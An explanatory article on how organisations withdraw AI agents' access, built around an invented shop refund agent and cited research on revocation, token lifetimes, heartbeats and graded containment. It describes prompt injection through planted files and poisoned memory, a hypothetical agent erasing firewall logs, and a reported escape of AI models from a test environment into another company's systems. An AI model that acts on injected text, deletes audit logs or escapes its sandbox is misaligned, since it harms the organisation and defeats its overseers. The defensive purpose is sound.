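# Revoking an AI Agent's Credentials, Raising Its Authentication Level and Reducing Its Permissions

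## An agent's access and the three ways to cut it back

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools and other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, manage calendars and deploy software, which requires access to databases, mailboxes or payment services. Sometimes the people who granted that access need to cut it back quickly, because the agent has started to misbehave or because someone may have stolen its credentials, the secrets it uses to prove its authority. They can revoke the credentials, demand stronger authentication, or reduce the agent's permissions. Administrators used all three methods on employees' accounts and ordinary software long before language models existed. The methods are harder to apply to agents, largely because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will try to do.

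### How an agent gets to act

Agents differ from earlier language-model systems in their loosely specified goals, long-term plans and ability to act on their own, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some agents also create other agents to handle parts of a task.

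The model receives a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, it writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that security decisions belong at the moment of the call. Until then the model has produced only text, but executing the call can have real effects, such as moving money.

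Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent that a parcel arrived broken. The agent looks up the order in the customer database, concludes that the shop owes a refund, and sends the refund service a request for $50. The refund service must check who or what is making the request (*authentication*) and decide whether that party may do what it asks (*authorization*). A *permission* is a right to perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading a customer's record or refunding an order. The *enforcement point* is the gateway or service that allows or refuses the request when it arrives, in this case the refund service.

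People often confuse authentication with authorization, and with agents this causes serious problems. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can present a valid token and still lack authority for a particular action. They also warn against treating the model's choice of a tool as authorization to use it. Another component has to decide whether to allow the action the model proposes.

*Delegation* means passing authority from a person or agent to another agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent gets authority. A user can delegate it, so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an organization can issue it to the agent's own identity. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use *grant* for the decision that gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. The grant is separate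 from the evidence for it, so someone can withdraw one and leave the other in place.

### Credentials and who can cancel them

That evidence is a *credential*, which is anything an agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Agents mostly use the same kinds of credentials as other software.

| Credential | What it is | Typical life | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A secret string that the agent sends with each request | Often until someone deletes it | The service that issued it, usually through the account holder's settings |
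| Access token | A credential, usually short-lived, that a service accepts as permission to act | Minutes to hours | The authorization server that issued it, provided the receiving service checks for cancellation |
| Refresh token | A longer-lived credential that serves only to obtain new access tokens | Days to months | The authorization server that issued it |
| Certificate | A signed statement that ties a cryptographic key to a name | Hours to years | The certificate authority that signed it |
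| Cloud role session | Temporary credentials for a program that takes on a role, meaning a named set of permissions in a cloud account | Minutes to hours | An administrator of the cloud account that owns the role |

Access and refresh tokens come from OAuth, a widely used authorization standard. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) name OAuth as a candidate standard for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also name SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program a cryptographic identity. An OAuth authorization server issues the tokens. It may belong to the shop or to an outside company, so in an emergency the team that notices the problem may have to ask someone else to cancel the token.

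The credentials also differ in how practical they are to revoke. Surapani and colleagues rate revocation of static API keys as manual and irregular, and say that revoking OAuth tokens depends on how the organization has set them up. They rate identities for running programs higher because these are short-lived and easy to replace. Another weakness of API keys is that a service accepts the right key from anyone who sends it, whether that is the intended agent or a thief.

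These credentials contain little information about purpose. An OAuth token carries *scopes*, labels for what it permits, but a scope such as "send email" does not specify the recipient or the task. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that attackers can steal keys when organizations keep them static, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Canceling a shared key also cuts off every program that uses it.

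### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The standard rule for how much access to give an agent is *least privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it among eight design principles for protecting computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (excerpted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Under this rule, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because there are fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

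Another of the eight, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and insisted that such systems update the remembered results whenever authority changes. Withdrawing an agent's access depends on this, because removing a permission from a central list has no effect at a service that still uses an earlier result. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which an organization gives a support agent broad access at start-up, and an attacker takes over a scheduling component inside the agent. The agent keeps relying on remembered authorization decisions, and the attacker moves from it to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

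Least privilege is tedious but feasible for an ordinary program, because a developer can read the code and list the permissions it needs. A payroll job, for example, needs to read the table of hours and write a payments file. An agent has no such code to read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as standing for all possible programs at once, because it can perform so many different functions. The paper also observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

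Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant preparing a report from approved records. The assistant could process the records locally, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Either plan would produce an adequate report. The outside-service plan may need every permission it includes, so an administrator who grants only what that plan needs would still grant more than the task requires. "The least set of privileges" therefore depends on which plan is chosen, and the agent makes that choice.

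They express the aim in a short formula. Write Π_q(g) for the set of plans that achieve goal g to quality q, A(π) for the permissions that plan π needs, and G for the permissions the agent currently holds. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, an adequate plan whose needs fit inside what it already has. If the search finds none, the agent can ask for a wider grant, settle for a reduced outcome or seek clarification. The formula also gives a useful way to think about cutting access back. Shrinking G rules out some plans, and the agent can keep working for as long as one adequate plan still fits.

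There is no finished official answer to these problems. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST center that published the draft ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the comments received and is still inviting more. In a related post, NIST describes many of the difficulties as the ones that have plagued identity management for decades. That is fair for shared keys and permissions nobody reviews, which have old and well-understood remedies, but less convincing for a program whose next step its own developer cannot predict.

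Organizations tend to grant too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub held more privilege than they needed. These figures cover cloud accounts and scripted jobs, so they show the habits organizations bring to agents rather than how they treat agents specifically.

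The evidence so far, mostly from preprints that test models on constructed scenarios, suggests that agents often use permissions they don't need. In one test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, 6 of the agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less powerful one would have been enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that agents make such choices more often after failed attempts, and that a prompt telling them to follow least privilege helps only a little once failures accumulate.

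That paper tried a different remedy, labeling each tool with its level of privilege. The labels made agents less likely to use powerful tools before trying all the standard ones, on every model where this problem occurred at a measurable rate. Irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect, so the reduction seems to have come from the information in the labels. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes retraining models to tolerate temporary failures and to treat a more powerful tool as a last resort. Both approaches are worth having, but they only change what an agent tends to choose, whereas an enforcement point can refuse a request outright. An agent may still ignore a label after a failure.

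### What each action changes

Consider the support agent's $50 refund request again. It can fail in three ways.

*Revocation* invalidates a credential or a grant before it expires. When the agent sends the refund request with its usual token, the refund service rejects the token regardless of the refund's details, because the agent no longer has valid proof of authority.

*Step-up authentication* requires stronger or fresher proof of identity before a request may proceed. The agent keeps its token and permissions, but the refund service holds the request until the proof arrives. A person might provide a code from a phone. Microsoft notes that agents usually do not present the signals that people give when they sign in, such as a second factor, a managed device or a location, so the stronger proof has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a well-protected cryptographic key or a human who vouches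 for the request.

*Permission reduction* leaves the agent's identity valid but removes some of what it may do. The refund service still recognizes the agent but rejects its refund request, because the agent no longer has permission to issue refunds. The agent can still look up the status of the same order.

In older usage, "revoke" has a broader meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as taking away previously authorized access, which would cover both revoking credentials and reducing permissions. The narrower meaning, which covers only credentials, is worth keeping because an administrator who has revoked an agent's credentials may believe its permissions are gone too. When an administrator disables an agent in Microsoft's identity system, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but its permission grants and group memberships stay in the directory. If anyone re-enables the agent, by mistake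 or with bad intent, it regains every permission without a fresh approval.

All three actions apply least privilege when an organization learns something new. It grants an agent access based on what it knows at the time about the task and the agent. Surapani and colleagues list later events that are reasons to revoke that access, including leaked credentials, abnormal patterns of calls and hostile instructions found in the agent's input. Their list also includes events that involve no misconduct, such as a completed task, a canceled workflow or a change of model. In each case, the agent has more access than the organization can now justify.

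In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, an organization gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

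### The refund agent on the day of the alarm

The shop's support agent, still an invented example, issues up to 20 refunds an hour at an average of $50, or about $1,000 an hour at full pace. It has three kinds of access:

- (a) a 60-minute access token for the refund service, with a 30-day refresh token that obtains the next access token when the current one runs out;
- (b) a key to the customer database, which never expires and which a nightly report job also uses;
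- (c) the right to direct a mail agent, which writes to customers and which a separate billing agent also directs.

An alarm goes off when the access token has 45 minutes left. By then, 12 refunds are in the queue, worth about $600 in total at the average amount. If the shop cancels the database key, both the support agent and the nightly report fail. If it shuts down the mail agent, the billing agent can no longer write to customers. If it lets the access token expire but leaves the refresh token active, the support agent can get a new access token.

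## Designing access so that it can be withdrawn

How quickly and cleanly a company can withdraw an agent's access depends largely on how it set that access up. The shop had trouble with its database key because, long before the alarm, somebody had given the same key to the support agent and the nightly report job.

### An identity and an owner for each agent

Each agent needs its own identity, with a key or certificate that no other program uses. If the support agent had its own key, the shop could cancel it and the report would still run that night. Shared keys also hinder investigations, because if one is used to copy customer records at 2 a.m., nobody can tell from the database log whether the agent or the report job did it. Microsoft, which sells identity software, warns that secrets shared across agents make revocation "slow and incomplete".

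According to *AI Identity* (2026), standards groups mostly treat agents as *workloads* (running programs) rather than as users. This makes it easier to give each agent its own identity, because frameworks such as SPIFFE already do this for workloads.

*Optional Traps* (2026) describes a small laboratory test in which several agents with separate signed identities attacked a gateway that offered them a bait credential. Three agents used the bait, and the gateway revoked each agent's access on first use, 39 to 59 seconds after serving the bait. It denied their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. The test provides little evidence on whether revocation prevents theft, because all 90 attempts to export data went to an address that did not exist. In another run, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions but used the bait instead. When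 agents have separate identities, a mistaken revocation stops only one of them.

Each agent also needs a named owner, a person who knows what it is for and can decide to stop it. Otherwise, whoever notices a problem has to search for someone willing to stop the agent while it keeps working. Microsoft recommends a written statement of purpose for each agent and an owner responsible for approvals and incident response. *AI Identity* describes a draft standard, AIMS, whose credentials would bind each agent to a human or organizational owner.

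### The register and its four states

The owner can only withdraw access that someone has written down. A register lists each agent with its owner, its credentials, the tools it may call and the other agents it may create or direct. Surapani and colleagues would also list the model it runs on, its memory stores and the data sources that can influence it. The shop could have learned in advance from a register that other programs also depended on the database key and the mail agent.

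A register can go out of date even if an agent's code never changes. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, so Surapani and colleagues want a new approval whenever an agent's tools change. They also warn of *shadow agents*, which employees set up without registering them, often with borrowed or shared keys. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not in it. Such a strict rule could tempt people to avoid the register. Surapani and colleagues expect heavy procedures to lead people to run agents in secret, and conclude that registering an agent has to be easier than hiding it.

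They give each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. For the shop's support agent, the states could work as follows:

- **Registered:** the agent has an entry and an owner, but no working credentials yet.
- **Active:** its credentials work, within its permissions.
- **Suspended:** every service refuses its requests, but its entry, history and settings remain.
- **Retired:** the agent will not return, and the shop keeps the entry as a record.

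Deleting the agent would also remove it from service, but it would erase the record that connects the agent's identifier in the logs to an owner, a purpose and a list of permissions. If the alarm turned out to be false, the shop would also have to rebuild the agent's access from memory. Suspension avoids both problems, but the agent keeps its old permissions, so its owner should review them before making it active again. Marking the agent as suspended in the register also has no effect unless the change reaches the services that accept its credentials. Microsoft therefore asks for a shutdown mechanism that "actually invalidates credentials and tokens".

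### Keys and checks outside the agent's reach

Many agents hold their own keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that many development frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which any code running inside the agent can usually read. An attacker may then trick the agent into revealing the keys.

The alternative is an intermediary that holds the keys and makes requests on the agent's behalf. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one set up for healthcare agents after an audit found keys in start-up scripts and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. A small separate program now runs beside each agent. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the program adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the answer. It also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests.

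This makes withdrawal much simpler. The shop could set the intermediary to refuse the support agent without changing the database key, because the agent would never have had it. The nightly report could keep using the same key.

An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the intermediary until someone closes that route, so the limits on rate and destination matter. The intermediary is also an attractive target because anyone who breaks into it gets every key it holds. Zhou and Zhang describe a tighter version called SUDP, in which the intermediary checks that the user approved a particular operation and then performs only that operation. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, so the design is not yet proven. There is also no common standard, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an Internet-Draft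 (a proposal without official standing). A company that adopts an intermediary today will probably have to build part of it or depend on one vendor's product.

The checks on the agent's requests should also run outside its process. If the shop's only limit on refunds were a line in the agent's instructions, a customer's message might lead the model to ignore it. An attacker who had taken over the program could remove a limit written in the agent's own code. The refund service can refuse a request even if the agent has been manipulated or taken over. Microsoft advises every downstream service to check the agent's role and permissions on each call instead of trusting the program that sent it. Regular drills then have to confirm that every gateway makes these checks.

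Zhou and Zhang add that checks inside an agent's framework may miss actions that bypass it, such as a web request from a browser or a process that a tool starts. Some of the systems they survey therefore intercept browser traffic or confine the tool's process.

Logs need the same protection. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent that installs security updates and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs, requiring human approval for any request to delete them, and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

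### A fallback for the agent's work

People hesitate to switch off something the business depends on. If nobody at the shop can issue a refund without the agent, its owner will be tempted to let it run while the investigation continues. The shop needs staff who can approve refunds by hand, a place to hold pending requests, and another way to write to customers if the mail agent has to stop.

The fallback need not replace everything the agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends *graceful degradation*, which means designing agents to keep working partially when some functions fail. The support agent could keep answering delivery questions while employees handle refunds. The shop should test this beforehand, since employees may have lost access to the refund system or forgotten how to use it.

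### How long a credential should last

The *exposure window* is the time between the decision to withdraw access and the moment access stops working. If the shop withdraws access only by refusing to renew the support agent's access token, the window lasts until the current token expires. With a 60-minute token, the agent can issue at most 20 refunds, or $1,000, during the window. Shortening the token's lifetime to 5 minutes reduces this to fewer than 2 refunds, about $83 on average, but increases the number of renewals from 24 to 288 a day.

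*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) expresses exposure as V = v × TTL, where v is the rate of operations and TTL ("time to live") is the credential's lifetime. If a credential lasts one minute, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests with it, while a program making 100 a second can make 6,000. A lifetime that is safe for an employee may therefore be far too long for an agent.

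Revoking a token can cut the time in which it can be misused to seconds, but only if someone notices the problem and the services either are notified of the revocation or check with the issuer on each request. Expiry depends on neither condition, so if a thief has copied only the access token, it stops working within the hour even if nobody discovers the theft.

A thief who also has the refresh token can get around that limit for up to 30 days, unless the shop cancels the refresh token too. Short lifetimes therefore complement revocation but cannot replace it.

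Short token lifetimes make agents depend more on the authorization server, because they must renew their tokens more often. With 5-minute tokens, a ten-minute failure of the server stops every agent that relies on it, while many agents with 60-minute tokens would keep working. But each renewal also gives the organization another chance to reconsider the agent's access, and it leaves a record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that every long-lived permission expire, that someone grant it again at intervals, and that each renewal appear in the audit log. When an agent delegates a permission, the recipient's copy may not outlast the original.

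*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) reports tokens that remain valid for hours, long enough for someone to repeat a delegated hotel booking many times. One protocol's guidelines recommend short-lived tokens but leave enforcement optional.

For refunds, the shop should have the refund service check the token with the issuer on every request. At full pace that is only 480 checks a day, and the token stops working almost immediately once the shop cancels it. The 5-minute lifetime is still useful because it limits how long a stolen token works if nobody notices the theft.

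### Heartbeats and limits on operations

A *heartbeat* is a short signed message that a controlling program sends at fixed intervals to prove it is still running. With heartbeat renewal, a credential works only while those messages keep arriving. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes this for agents that create many sub-agents. If the parent agent stops sending heartbeats, its sub-agents' credentials lapse. A service can check whether a credential is still valid using a stored key and its own clock, without contacting the issuer.

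The method works well when a controller crashes or loses its connection, because its agents lose their authority without anyone having to act. But a heartbeat proves only that the controller is running. A hijacked controller can keep sending heartbeats, and a network fault can block a healthy controller's heartbeats and stop its agents unnecessarily. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that heartbeats and short lifetimes share a gap, because before a credential lapses, an agent may have used it to obtain another token or start a job that never checks the credential again.

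An *operation limit* makes a credential expire after n operations instead of after a set time. The agent must then obtain a new credential, which the issuer refuses if someone has withdrawn the agent's access. The agent can therefore perform at most n operations after its access is withdrawn, however fast it works. Parakhin notes that the OpenID Foundation, a standards organization, has also proposed credentials with such limits.

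Unlike a time limit, this protects the shop if refunds are issued faster than usual. The figure of 20 refunds for a 60-minute token assumes that the agent works at its usual speed. A thief with a script might issue 20 a minute if the refund service allowed it. The table gives the largest loss after the shop decides to refuse renewal, assuming an average refund of $50.

| Limit on the credential | At 20 refunds an hour | At 20 refunds a minute | Renewals a day at 20 refunds an hour |
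|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 refunds ($1,000) | 1,200 refunds ($60,000) | 24 |
| 5 minutes | Fewer than 2 (about $83) | 100 refunds ($5,000) | 288 |
| 50 refunds | 50 refunds ($2,500) | 50 refunds ($2,500) | About 10 |
| 2 refunds | 2 refunds ($100) | 2 refunds ($100) | 240 |

At the agent's usual pace, a limit of 50 refunds is worse than a 60-minute token, because the agent would take two and a half hours to reach the limit. Parakhin's simulations also show that the better choice depends on speed. When one agent performed 100 operations per time step, a 60-step lifetime allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations, immediate notice from the issuer allowed 500, and a limit of 50 operations allowed 50. These results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent's speed was constant, so they illustrate the arithmetic more than they test it. When ten slower agents passed authority down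 a chain, a limit of 60 operations allowed about 32 on average, compared with 30 for expiry and 15 for immediate notice.

Operation limits also don't account for how much harm each operation does. A thief who can issue two more refunds can choose the two most expensive orders, and Parakhin treats this as an open problem. If several agents hold separate limits, the total number of operations allowed is the sum of those limits. The enforcement point has to keep the count, since a hijacked agent could ignore its own counter. If several services accept the same credential, they would have to share one count.

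Parakhin estimates that a limit of 50 operations adds a check to 2% of operations, and a limit of 10 adds one to 10%. Below a limit of about 5, the overhead approaches that of immediate notice. Operation limits therefore make the most sense for fast, lightweight requests, such as reading the customer database. The shop gains little from an operation limit on refunds if it already checks each refund with the issuer.

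### Official guidance and the banks' response

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced the agencies' joint guidance on May 1, 2026. Besides the measures on registers and logs, the agencies ask organizations to give each agent its own keys, replace long-lived secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete, and require an agent to present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. They also recommend that organizations test their procedures for containing a compromised agent and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

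The advice on expiry suits an agent that prepares a single report better than one that answers customers all day and never finishes its job. The agencies don't say how long the second agent's credential should last, so the shop has to set a limit based on how fast the agent works and how much harm its mistakes could do. NIST has not finished its work on agent identity, and the joint guidance cites NIST only for its general security and risk frameworks.

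US banks tightened their controls on AI agents after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* relies on unnamed sources and does not link the measures to particular banks. Four sources said that banks were limiting what their internal agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said that banks were restricting agents' credentials and adding agents to their existing identity management programs.

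A single source reported other changes: limits on how long agents may work and how much they may do, and tests of backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Four sources described earlier-stage work, in which banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created, and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials.

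Many of the banks had limits on agents' access before the incident and have since made them stricter, according to cash.ch's *Insider*, a German-language account credited to Reuters. None of the banks had suffered such an attack, so the stricter limits are a precaution, and there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

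## Choosing between the three actions

When the alarm goes off at the shop, nobody knows yet what caused it. Someone may have copied the support agent's token, or a customer may have tricked the agent into issuing refunds it should refuse. The agent may also be correctly refunding a load of parcels broken in a delivery van crash. The wrong response can stop useful work without stopping the harm.

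### Matching the action to the cause

Revocation is the right action when a credential is in the wrong hands. If a thief is using a copy of the support agent's token, the shop could remove the agent's right to issue refunds, but the thief could still do anything else the token allows. Revoking the token makes it useless to both the thief and the agent, and the shop can then give the agent a new one.

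Step-up authentication is the right choice when it is unclear who is using an agent's credentials. For example, refund requests might arrive with a valid token from a server the agent has never used. A colleague may have moved the agent to that server, or someone may have stolen the token. If the refund service asks for new proof of identity, it blocks a thief who has only the token but lets the agent continue once its owner provides the proof.

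Reducing permissions is the right choice when an agent is correctly identified but does more than it should. If an agent starts refunding orders nobody complained about, replacing its token probably won't stop it, because the same agent will receive the new one. Removing its permission to issue refunds will prevent further refunds and still let it answer delivery questions.

| What has happened | First action | Why another action alone falls short |
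|---|---|---|
| Someone has copied the agent's credential | Revoke it | With reduced permissions, the thief keeps whatever remains |
| A valid credential is in use, but nobody is sure by whom | Demand stronger authentication | Revocation stops a legitimate agent if the doubt is unfounded |
| The right agent is doing too much | Reduce its permissions | The agent passes identity checks and would misuse a new credential too |
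| Hostile text has taken over the agent | Reduce its permissions, then remove the text | A new credential would go to the same manipulated agent |
| A manipulated agent has also leaked its key | Revoke the key and reduce permissions | Either action alone leaves the thief or the agent free to continue |
| A thief has the account of a person the agent acts for | Secure that account and cancel the agent's tokens for it | The thief could direct other agents through the same account |
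| Nobody knows | Suspend the agent or hold its risky requests | Any narrower action is a guess |

Hostile text in an agent's input causes the most confusion, because the agent is genuine. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this threat on supercomputing clusters. An attacker plants instructions in a shared data file, and an agent that reads the file starts following them with all its user's access. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, and the usual checks succeed because the credentials are valid and the user has permission for each action.

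Step-up authentication does little here if the agent itself can supply the proof, but a person who sees the actual request might notice that something is wrong. Surapani and colleagues list poisoned memory as a reason to revoke an agent's access. Revocation doesn't remove the hostile text from the agent's stored memory, so someone also has to clean the memory before the agent gets new credentials.

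In another mixed case, a user with low privileges manipulates an agent with high privileges into doing something the user could not do directly. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the established term *confused deputy* for such an agent. For example, a junior employee might persuade the support agent to refund a friend's order. The shop could block that employee, but another could do the same until the refund service also checks the requester's authority.

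### Reading the signs

The cause of an agent's unusual behavior is often hard to tell from the evidence. Microsoft's identity system compares each agent's activity with its past activity and flags it as risky when, for example, it uses unfamiliar resources, signs in unusually often, or tries to access something without permission. Microsoft's descriptions of these signals mostly suggest an attacker. For instance, a failed access attempt can mean that someone is trying out a stolen token.

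An agent doing legitimate work could set off all three signals, for example because its owner gave it a new kind of task or because its first tool failed and it is trying others. The signals are therefore more often a reason to investigate than proof that the agent is at fault. A different kind of signal, that the agent signed in on behalf of a user whose account looks compromised, is more useful because it points investigators to that account.

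To tell theft from misbehavior, the shop can also compare the refund service's log with the agent's own record of its tool calls. Requests that appear only in the refund service's log suggest that someone else is using the token, provided the agent's record is complete and an attacker cannot edit it. If the strange refunds appear in both, the agent made them, and the next step is to read the messages it received beforehand.

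Such an investigation takes time. Microsoft lists all its risk detections for agents as "offline", which means it calculates them after the activity, not during the sign-in. An agent may therefore have done damage before it appears on the risk report.

### Graded responses

Several designs let an organization begin with a mild response and escalate if the evidence gets worse. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) presents Google's plan for controlling access by employees and agents. The system checks each action on each piece of data against fixed rules. An AI-based component then assesses whether the action makes sense given the person's job, the sensitivity of the data and recent activity. The component can allow the request, deny it or issue a *challenge*.

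A challenge requires more information before a request may proceed. Someone might have to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. A *containment* lasts longer and removes some or all of the person's or agent's access. Passing the right challenge lifts some containments, but the security team lifts others only after interviewing the person and their manager.

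In Valente and Zalewski's main example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. Both the agent and the employee who prompted it have valid credentials. The system challenges the employee to confirm that they intended the request and then to get approval from the team that owns the document. If the employee fails the challenges and a slower analysis finds a suspicious pattern, the system contains the employee.

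The order makes sense when nobody knows whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or the employee is stealing data, because the first challenge helps distinguish the two. However, the paper describes a vision and has no measurements of how often the system would challenge honest employees, or how often they would approve a bad request out of habit.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) worry more about the harm an intervention can cause. If a bank shuts down a trading agent in the middle of a series of trades, it may be left with unhedged positions. Their framework, MI9, therefore reserves termination for emergencies and has four milder levels. AEGIS, the prototype that Li and colleagues built for supercomputing clusters, also has four levels, but the last is termination.

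| Level | MI9 | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people check its high-risk decisions | The cluster limits the agent's processor time and memory |
| 2 | The agent finishes its current task but cannot make new plans until someone reviews it | The agent loses access to shared files |
| 3 | The agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions of them | The cluster suspends the agent's job |
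| 4 | The agent runs in isolation, where its tools return realistic but simulated responses | The cluster ends the job and revokes the credentials |

MI9 scores each agent for its autonomy, its ability to adapt and how much it remembers between sessions, and applies stronger containment to the highest-scoring agents for the same violation. In an example for an investment bank, a trading agent operating during market hours would be monitored more closely if it deviated from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It would lose some of its tools if it traded an unauthorized instrument, and it would be isolated if a position exceeded 150% of its limit.

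Both sets of levels are based on the assumption that the agent itself is misbehaving. They make less sense for a stolen credential, because limiting the agent's processor time doesn't affect a thief who uses its key from another machine. AEGIS revokes credentials only at its last level, but in a clear case of theft, revocation should be the first step. The shop therefore needs to judge the likely cause before it can use levels based on severity.

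The evidence for either system is limited. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 invented scenarios but stopped only about 58% of the attempts before they were complete. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs and also scored the results, so the figures are weak evidence about real agents.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a real machine. It detected all four kinds of attack in three trials each, after a median of about half a second. Almost all of that delay comes from the reporting interval, because the monitor reports once a second and the attacks started midway between reports. By then the agent had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is little data but enough for a password or a key.

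AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions. If those actions were independent and typical, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a support agent that issues 20 refunds an hour would trigger more than one false alarm an hour on average.

### A trust score that falls and recovers

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, turn escalation into arithmetic. Their system, AgentCap, gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1 and updates it after every outcome:

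- after an anomaly, t becomes t(1 − d);
- after a normal outcome, t becomes t + r(1 − t).

Here d is the decay rate and r is the recovery rate. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, d is 0.3 and r is 0.01. Each anomaly thus removes 30% of the remaining score, so three in a row give

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.560, then 0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392, then 0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274.

The agent loses its permission to write or change anything after the second anomaly. After the third, its score is below 0.3, and AgentCap revokes all its permissions and puts it in a sandbox, where it can't affect anything outside it.

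Recovery is much slower, because a normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The second anomaly lowered the score from 0.560 to 0.392, which widened the gap from 0.440 to 0.608. After n normal outcomes the gap is 0.608 × 0.99ⁿ, so the agent needs 33 of them to bring the gap back to 0.440 or less. Such slow recovery is reasonable when an attacker might behave well for a while to regain access, but a harmless agent needs just as many normal outcomes to recover.

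AgentCap also counts its own refusals as anomalies. This helps it detect an agent that is probing for gaps in the rules, but it also means one false anomaly can lead to more. In the published banking policy, an agent starts with a score of 0.8, the minimum for sending money. One false anomaly lowers the score to 0.560, so AgentCap refuses the agent's next payment. That refusal lowers the score to 0.392, and retrying the payment lowers it to 0.274, which would put the agent in the sandbox.

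Occasional errors can add up even without retries. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags every twentieth outcome of a harmless agent. By the same formulas, the agent falls below 0.3 at the seventh false flag, after 140 outcomes. If each refund counts as one outcome, the shop's agent would reach that point in seven hours at full pace.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings for the score and its thresholds. Depending on the setting, the system put an agent in the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies. It allowed the legitimate request in every trial, but each trial included only one, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms over a working day.

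On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which agents encounter hostile text meant to steer them, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 percentage points. Because AgentCap also checks every request separately, these results do not isolate the effect of the trust score.

### Acting before the cause is certain

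The shop may have to act while it is still unsure whether anything is wrong. It can make two mistakes: let a misbehaving agent continue, or stop a harmless one. Let L be the loss from waiting if the alarm is true, C the cost of stopping the agent if the alarm is false, and p the probability that the alarm is true. Waiting costs pL on average and stopping costs (1 − p)C, so stopping is cheaper when

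pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

An hour of fraudulent refunds at full pace would cost the shop L = $1,000. Suppose an hour without the agent costs C = $200 in staff time and lost goodwill. The threshold is then 200/1,200, or about 17%. The shop should stop the agent if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds this threshold, even if the alarm is probably false.

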